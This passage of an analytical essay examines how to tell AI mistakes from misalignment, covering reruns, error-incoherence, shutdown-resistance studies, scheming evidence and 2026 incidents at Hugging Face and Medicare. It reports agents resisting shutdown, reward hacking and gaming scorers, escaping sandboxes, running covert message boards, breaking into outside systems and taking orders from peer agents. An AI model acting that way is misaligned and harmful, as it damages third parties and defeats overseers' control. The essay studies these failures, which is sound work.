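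The shunter broke the rule and produced the joined train that the railway wanted, whereas the agent broke it and got a passing score by destroying the customer records that the company wanted its software to work with. The agent could do that without malice, and the company may have encouraged it by writing tests that an empty database could pass. Correcting those tests would remove this opportunity but might leave the agent's goal in place. The agent might cheat only on tests like these, or on any test that it can't pass honestly, and the company can't find out which by relabeling what the agent did.

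## Tests that could tell an AI mistake from misalignment

The company could find out more by running the agent again. A developer who has kept a copy of an agent and its instructions can give it the same task a thousand times, change one sentence and repeat the experiment, and examine some of what goes on inside the model as it works. Nobody could replay the morning when Julie Thao hung the wrong bag, or test whether a different bag on the counter would have changed what she did. To apply Dekker's substitution test to a nurse, an investigator has to ask her colleagues whether they would have done the same, but an investigator can put an AI agent back in the situation and count how often it does the same thing.

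### Running the same case again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may delete the live database in one run and leave it alone in the next. Rerunning the task 1,000 times can show how often the agent deletes the database, but not why. If it does so in 990 runs, something about this agent and this task reliably causes the deletion. If it does so in 3, the original deletion was bad luck, though even a rare deletion is a problem for the company.

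Rare behaviour is easy to miss. An agent that deletes the database in 1 run out of 100, on average, will often get through 30 runs without doing so:

P(no deletion in 30 runs) = 0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

Even 1,000 runs without deleting a database can't rule out a deletion rate of 3 in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. If customers gave that agent 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would delete about 300 databases a day.

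Running other models on the same task helps show how much the situation contributes. If a dozen models from different companies all delete the database, something in the task probably leads them to do it, but if only one does, its developer should look harder at that model. The rerun has to resemble the original closely, and an agent may behave differently if it identifies the rerun as a test.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

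In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues used reruns to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The idea came from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein. He had asked five scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. He called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also warned that clever plans can look incoherent to people who don't understand them.

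The 2026 paper relies on measurement instead of opinion, splitting a model's error on a task into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one; the term doesn't refer here to prejudice or hindsight bias. Variance is how much the model's results scatter around their average.

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0. If its errors are all scatter, it has an incoherence of 1. Suppose a model attempts a programming task 100 times, and one test checks each attempt, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model fails 20 times, so its average score is 0.8:

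bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

variance = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

incoherence = 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8

For a single test of this kind, the incoherence is always 1 minus the failure rate. Over a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. For multiple-choice questions they use a more complicated measure of distance, but other versions gave similar results.

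The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This is better evidence that longer reasoning causes incoherence, but it doesn't settle the matter. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can do so for several. The difference in incoherence would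 then be due to the questions.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and made most of them slightly less incoherent. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance without changing the bias, as theory predicts. Averaging is little help to an agent that takes actions, such as deleting or backing up data, because actions can't be averaged.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it on the general-knowledge test. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right target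 faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the measure cannot separate

Variance between runs is a poor guide to whether an agent made a mistake. Suppose the company runs three agents 100 times each and scores only whether the live database survives.

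| Agent | Deletions | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the live database for the practice copy | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes misreads the name | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Sometimes deletes the database knowing that the company forbids it | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first agent is mistaken, but its errors are pure bias, which the paper associates with misalignment. The third agent knowingly does what the company has forbidden, yet it gets the same score as the second, which is careless. Industrial accidents can also follow a pattern. Chapanis could fix the B-17's problem because its pilots kept confusing the same two switches.

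*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, makes the related criticism that the smallest models in the imitation experiment failed consistently because they lacked the ability to do better, which is not evidence of a wrong goal. One of the paper's authors replied that a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. This is true, but it implies that the measure does not distinguish an inability from a goal.

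RobertM also objects that incoherence is a proportion, so a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth would count as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it would hardly ever fail. The reply was that such a model would still be safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. That may be true, but a model can still do serious harm in a single run, such as destroying a database.

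The disagreement about deception is harder to resolve. RobertM argues that a model hiding a bad goal could look incoherent but friendly while anyone was measuring it. The author answered that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. Both can be right, because the bad outcomes would count as bias under the definition if the test included them, but a model that behaved well throughout the test would show only its ordinary errors.

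The researchers accepted other criticisms. One agreed that the term "incoherence" had misled readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for systems far more capable than people. They now call the measure "error-incoherence". A defender of the paper argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence against a wrong goal. This evidence does seem weak, because the tasks had known answers and the researchers did not think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Their most reliable result is that a single run of a long task is a poor guide to the next.

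### Changing one instruction

An experimenter can learn more about why an agent acted by changing something that should matter under one explanation but not another. Longer couplings would have been such a test for British Rail's shunters. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran one on AI systems that seemed to resist being switched off.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, and many readers attributed this to an instinct for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model went straight on to the shutdown, so even looking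 around first counted as a failure to comply.

| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allow a shutdown, which takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

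OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clearest instructions, over 500 runs each. If the models had mainly wanted to survive, the threat of replacement should have increased their resistance, and finishing the maths should have made little difference. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the models were trying to complete the task and did not know which instruction took priority. They regard this as evidence of accident risk, not misalignment, which they describe as a model pursuing "its own agenda".

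A reader objected that the second version was already fairly clear, since someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to hand over their pen if asked would not normally hide it. The researchers replied that the model often seemed to think it was in something more like an escape room, where a voice announcing the end of the game may be part of the puzzle. If so, it resisted because it was mistaken about its situation.

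In Palisade's own tests, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often continued to resist. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules. Similar instructions also produced quite different behaviour in different models, which unclear instructions alone can't explain.

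Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models resisted in order to finish the task, but how worrying that is remains in dispute. Almost any task is easier to complete if nobody switches the system off, so a system with no wish to survive could still conclude, on each new task, that it should avoid a shutdown. One commenter thought this reasoning explained the data better than ambiguity did, and that clear instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is much less dangerous than one it carries from task to task, because users can add limits to a prompt.

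That answer is reassuring only if users think of the right limits beforehand. One sentence was enough to change the behaviour in the experiment, but the researchers don't claim that it would work elsewhere. A new instruction can also give an agent a reason to comply without showing what it would have done in the many situations that no instruction covers.

### Apes, anecdotes and scheming

Shutdown resistance is one of several behaviours that researchers have described as scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a misaligned goal. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and think scheming is possible, but they object to the quality of the evidence.

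A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers treated such moments as proof that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would do the same. But when he recorded every session and reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

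Summerfield and colleagues find similar anecdotes in research on AI. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test designed to block software. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. In another study, models cheated at chess against a strong program. The evidence was good for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones.

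Many of the studies also lack a control condition. If a researcher tells a model to reach a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, the model may waver because the instructions conflict. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing this with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the first result is little evidence of a desire to survive. In a study where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The study therefore shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

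The critics also distrust words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has a settled character. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison is fair for a conversation about an imaginary company but weaker for an agent with real passwords, because its victims lose their data whether or not it was playing a part.

Researchers who report such cases can reply that they never claimed to measure how common the behaviour is. One team that found a model lying about insider trading called the result an "existence proof". Developers should take a single well-documented lie as seriously as engineers take a single cracked wing. But the case has to be evidence of misalignment, and if a model underperforms because its prompt told it to, that shows only that it follows instructions.

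The complaint about contrived stories has also become less persuasive since 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real platform outside the scope of their test. Investigators can't tell from the attack alone what the agents were pursuing, so they still need controls. Anyone who dismisses such an event as confusion needs them too, since Summerfield and colleagues say that the methods used so far don't support strong claims either way.

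### Looking inside the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. Google DeepMind's researchers had a model classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it did not comply, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Among runs with a warning about the shutdown, 89 per cent of the failures included the thought that the message might be part of the challenge. Since 16 per cent of runs were failures, only about 2 per cent of all runs were failures without that thought:

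0.16 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 0.018

A model's written reasoning would be useful to an accident investigator, but it may not be complete or honest. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Nobody has established how often a truthful model would leave out such a detail, so it is unclear whether these omissions are deception, as some writers call them. There is also evidence that training a model not to reveal bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to leave them out while the behaviour continues. An investigator can therefore use an incriminating passage as evidence but can't conclude much from the lack of one.

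Investigators can also examine the model's internal activity with a probe, as Shah and colleagues propose. This method doesn't rely on what the model writes. But to test whether a probe detects deception, researchers need examples that they already know to be lies or honest mistakes, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that they don't yet have enough. A model's false statement could be either, and people can't reliably tell which, so they can't reliably label the examples a probe would learn from.

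Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about a study that concluded models often know when they are being tested, because they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. A program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't necessarily know whether its own computer is indoors. If a probe finds that the agent registered the word "live" in the database's name, the investigator still has to find out whether that affected the deletion. The best check would be to alter that part of the model's activity and run the case again. If the agent behaves the same way, the word probably had no effect.

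### A label that changed the model

In the tests discussed so far, the investigator's description of an act does not affect the agent. It did in a study that Anthropic published in late 2025, because the description was part of the training. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways, but less so when the researchers described the hack as acceptable during training.

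In this experiment, the same kind of act changed the model differently depending on how its trainers had described the act. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to break rules when doing so is rewarded, whereas a model with permission learns only that this exercise allows a trick. Sociologists in the tradition of Becker's labelling theory similarly thought that people treated as deviant may come to act that way. Dekker likewise warns that threats of punishment in hospitals lead staff to hide workarounds, although an experiment on language models doesn't show how hospital staff behave.

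So labels can matter a great deal, but the result doesn't support the view that "misaligned" is only a label. The researchers' only evidence that the description mattered was that the models behaved differently in later tests. If misalignment were just a matter of what observers called it, the researchers would have had nothing to find in those tests.

During training, describing a hack as acceptable can affect what a model learns from it, but a company whose agent has already deleted its records can't change that agent by calling the deletion a misunderstanding. A model can still learn a hack that was permitted, so its developers have to correct the scoring anyway if they want it to do the intended task.

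### Testing the three explanations

To compare its three explanations, the company with the deleted database should run each version of the case many times on a copy.

| Change to the case | The agent misread the name | It lost track of the ban | It knew of the ban but wanted the tests to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the two databases very different names | Deletions should stop | Deletions should continue | Deletions should continue |
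| Repeat the ban just before the agent acts | Deletions should continue | Deletions should stop | Deletions may continue |

These two changes can separate a misreading from the other explanations fairly well. Unlike the proportion of variance, they can also identify an agent that keeps deleting live data after a clear and recent order not to, whether it does so in every run or in 1 out of 100.

The result is hard to interpret if the agent stops when the company repeats the ban. The agent may have forgotten the ban, or it may have remembered it and given it too little weight until someone insisted. Its written reasoning might help distinguish the two. The company could also give it equally vague instructions in a task where deleting data would not help it finish. If the agent reads vague instructions as permission to delete data only when deletion helps it finish, it has a disposition that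 nobody intended.

Rewriting the software tests so that an empty database fails them would probably stop the deletions under all three explanations. The company should therefore make the change, but doing so wouldn't show which explanation was right. Investigators who follow the new view and fix the tests first may lose their best chance to find out why the agent deleted the data, unless they keep a copy of the original case.

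However many times a company reruns the agent, someone still has to decide whose instructions count, how clear an order must be before ignoring it is more than a misunderstanding, and which new situations are similar enough to the old one to be a fair test. If the agent deletes the database in 3 out of 1,000 runs despite a clear ban, the company also has to decide whether to keep using it. The answer might reasonably differ between a shop's mailing list and a hospital's records, even with the same agent.

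## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were labelled

In 2026 several AI companies had to explain why their own agents had broken into other people's computers during tests, and they used different words for it. Labels may follow interests, in which case each company would have chosen the word least damaging to it. They may also follow outcomes, so that people would have given the same behaviour a worse name once it had harmed somebody. One of the incidents is documented well enough to test both ideas.

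### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were meant to take the test inside an isolated environment, but they escaped. They obtained private code and some internal data in the attack, which no human had ordered.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The description of the attack had changed, though what the agents had done was the same. Hugging Face had some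 reason to be friendly, since OpenAI was helping with the investigation and had given it special access to OpenAI's models for defence. But Hugging Face had also learned that the agents weren't sent by a criminal gang, which is a good reason to describe the attack differently.

OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident" in that first announcement and said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The next day Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to the company. The word does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and the article quotes Sam Altman referring to "a significant security incident". A week later Fortune (2026) went to the other extreme, claiming in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

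Much better evidence appeared on August 26, when OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate technical reports. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

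Fortune's heading turned out to be wrong. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face. The systematic check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. Greenblatt (2026) summarized the results on Redwood's website the next day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. His post describes the same investigation, so it is not a second confirmation.

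OpenAI's technical report changed the label from "security incident" to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". A company that only wanted to protect its product would have had good reason to keep the earlier label, which suggests weak security. OpenAI adopted the more damaging word, "misaligned", after reviewing the agents' reasoning and training, so the evidence probably contributed to the change. But its investigators could hardly have avoided the word anyway, because an independent report was due the same day.

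### What interests explain

OpenAI's interests show more clearly in the terms of the outside investigation than in its vocabulary. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. At OpenAI's request, one of these was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

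Wijk and colleagues disclosed all this. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They stated that the report noted anything OpenAI had removed that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected some drafting decisions. Their findings were still bad for OpenAI. The limits matter most for the questions they couldn't ask, because a company that had merely been unlucky with one test would want those questions answered.

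On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had worked hard to address "misaligned model activity", and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. IBTimes UK still used the word "rogue" in its headline, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

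Bonta and OpenAI had each chosen words that suited them. A court can order OpenAI to improve its safeguards but can't order an agent to do anything, so Bonta had to attribute the break-in to the company. "Misalignment" had become the safer word for OpenAI because it presented the break-in as an example of an unsolved scientific problem that its competitors share.

Yet Anthropic and Meta, which also had to explain incidents involving their agents, stressed that their evaluations had been misconfigured. That word protects the model's reputation by placing the fault in the test. A company that wants to limit the damage can therefore choose either word. The theory that people choose labels that suit their interests can explain each choice afterwards but could not have predicted it, so the theory is much weaker than it looks in any single case.

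Interests may have more influence on whether the public hears about an incident at all. Google confirmed its case only after press reports. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. The figure also depends on the label, since Bonta's office counted "cyber incidents" and the complaint counted occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

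Some disagreements about the Hugging Face attack are simpler because they concern facts. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on this prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale but was not experimental. If OpenAI is right about the prototype, "released" is a factual error, whether or not one sympathises with the attorney general's position.

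### The same behaviour before anyone was hurt

OpenAI's agents had behaved in similar ways for two months before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were again using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It repaired the weaknesses it knew of, and the tests resumed on July 7.

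At the time, OpenAI mostly handled these events as security faults. After the attack, they were described as evidence of misalignment, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) called them "warning signs". An outcome effect would produce this kind of change in language. But the agents also behaved worse in July than in May, so part of the change was justified. A cleaner comparison would need two groups of agents that behaved identically, only one of which happened to cause harm.

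On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post summarizing it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the blog post says they "should have". "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to admitting fault.

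Hindsight makes it hard to judge how clear the signals were, except on June 27. The staff themselves found, without knowing about Hugging Face, that agents had set up a forbidden channel and were using an internal service to get around the network. This finding is better evidence for Bonta's word "predictable" than his observation that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Even so, in June the staff could have predicted another escape, but it was much less obvious that the next one would end in Hugging Face's servers.

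OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. During the investigation, however, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

### Misconfigured tests and misaligned agents

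Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during evaluations dating back to April, and it emphasized that the evaluations were misconfigured. A single break-in can involve both a misconfigured test and a misaligned agent.

The Hugging Face attack required both faulty isolation and agents willing to exploit it. In Hopkins's terms, each was necessary but not sufficient. Better isolation would have kept the agents in their environment, and agents that respected the limits of their task would have left Hugging Face alone even with a way out. A few agents did leave it alone, and one of them wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after looking at what the others were doing.

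OpenAI produced evidence about both. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

So agents mostly turned to the board when they were stuck. OpenAI also reports that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software its customers use. Both results suggest that the situation mattered a great deal, as the new view would predict.

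The agents that got stuck in July were doing something that had worked for them in training. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

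That makes "outlier scenario" a doubtful description. The combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and a shared message board may have been rare, but the tendency also appeared outside it. California's complaint describes another escape on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run. Outside investigators could not examine the training, so they could not check OpenAI's account of it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

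The two explanations do compete when a faulty test misleads the agent. If somebody types a real company's address into a list of practice targets, an agent that attacks the company believes it has permission. The agent has made a mistake, and the misconfiguration fully explains the attack. Whether the incidents at Anthropic and Meta were of this kind depends on what each agent believed its target was. An agent may also start out honestly confused, notice that the target is real and carry on. The word "misconfigured" would be accurate in all these cases, so it can't establish whether the agent knew its target was real.

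The UK AI Security Institute used a more cautious label for agents' behaviour in its own cyber tests, counting actions as "unsanctioned" if nobody had permitted them, whatever the agent knew or wanted. This lets investigators count such actions without first agreeing on a cause. The disadvantage is that the total doesn't distinguish agents that misread the limits of their task from agents that ignored them.

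### How the scoring of cheats changed a measurement

A label can also change a number that people use to judge how capable AI systems are. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

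An invented example shows how this can happen. A model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30.

| How the 30 cheats count | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Left out | 40 / 70 = 57% |
| As successes | 70 / 100 = 70% |

If the cheats count as failures, the model succeeds less than half the time and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. The horizon is longer under either of the other rules. Long tasks are scarce and hard to complete without cheating, so a few cheats among them can change the estimate a lot.

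People can agree on what the model did in every run and still use different rules for counting cheats. The right rule depends on what the number is for. A manager deciding how much work to hand over should count a cheat as a failure, because the work isn't done. Someone worried about what the model could do against its developers' wishes has reason to look at the highest figure too, since getting around a test can take a lot of skill. Dekker's complaint that error counts depend on the counter's categories is fair here, but METR addressed it by reporting all three results.

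Deciding which runs contain a cheat is also difficult. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. A programmer who reuses existing code may be saving time or copying the answer, depending on instructions that the person who set the task may never have written down.

### What the agents were after

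OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were reward hacking, but they differ over what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were looking for information about how the test's scorer worked.

To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that was meant to prove it had broken into its practice target. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many therefore looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

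The attack on Hugging Face grew partly out of the agents' mistake about the scorer. If they had known the truth, they would have had far less reason to attack anyone. However, they were not mistaken about whether they had permission. A single label for the whole incident would leave out one of these facts.

The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, of which these were the main ones:

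| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30 per cent. OpenAI mentions both motives in its blog post, and an agent might study an earlier attempt for either reason, so the gap between the accounts is narrower than it first appears. The difference still matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would remove the incentive for an agent that is only looking for answers but would not stop one that studies how people check its work. Such an agent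 could undermine other tests as well.

These counts may be biased. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol classify it, and the same model had powered some of the attackers. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not have time to check the motives in detail.

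It is also unclear whether all the agents were still trying to pass the test. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one said that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another recognized that it should not do unauthorized harm to Hugging Face, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. It may have mistaken a peer for someone entitled to give orders, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in some settings, or it may have accepted the first excuse to continue.

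Rerunning the agent without the message board, or with a reminder that other agents can't grant permission, would help tell these explanations apart. The outside investigators had no access to the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers, a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. OpenAI did not delete the model, so somebody could still run the comparison in a properly isolated environment.

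## Accountability for AI failures without blame

OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but that didn't help Hugging Face. A restorative response to a failure like this involves three parties: the people harmed, the organizations that built and deployed the agent, and the agent itself. To meet the needs of the people harmed, the organizations can notify them promptly, repair the damage or pay for it. The agent has no money, and there is little reason to think its apology would express remorse. But its developers can change it, and it may be able to give a useful account of what it did.

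Forward-looking accountability is easier to apply, because it asks only who at the company will make which changes.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research public medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

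OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent did consult credentials. The government has not published the findings of its own review, so the public can't tell which account is right.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, during a review of billions of old training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, 92 days after the intrusion. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and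 9 inside the Australian government.

### Who was hurt and what they needed

As far as anyone has shown, no patient lost money or privacy. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". The restorative questions help explain how both can be true, because people can have needs after an incident that did them little harm.

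| Who was affected | What they needed | Who owed it | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's staff | Prompt notice and technical evidence | OpenAI | A late email that offered a briefing and evidence |
| People whose records Medicare holds | Reliable word on whether anyone had seen their records | OpenAI and the government | Assurances in September, and a review with unpublished findings |
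| Other organizations the agents may have reached | A search for further intrusions | OpenAI | A review of tests back to November 2025 |
| Users of government websites | Websites that are harder to break into | The agencies that run them | Repairs to the portal and a wider security review |

An inquiry that looked only for a culprit could easily miss the last row. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The agency therefore had problems of its own to fix, although weak security doesn't excuse an intruder.

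### How OpenAI's response measures up

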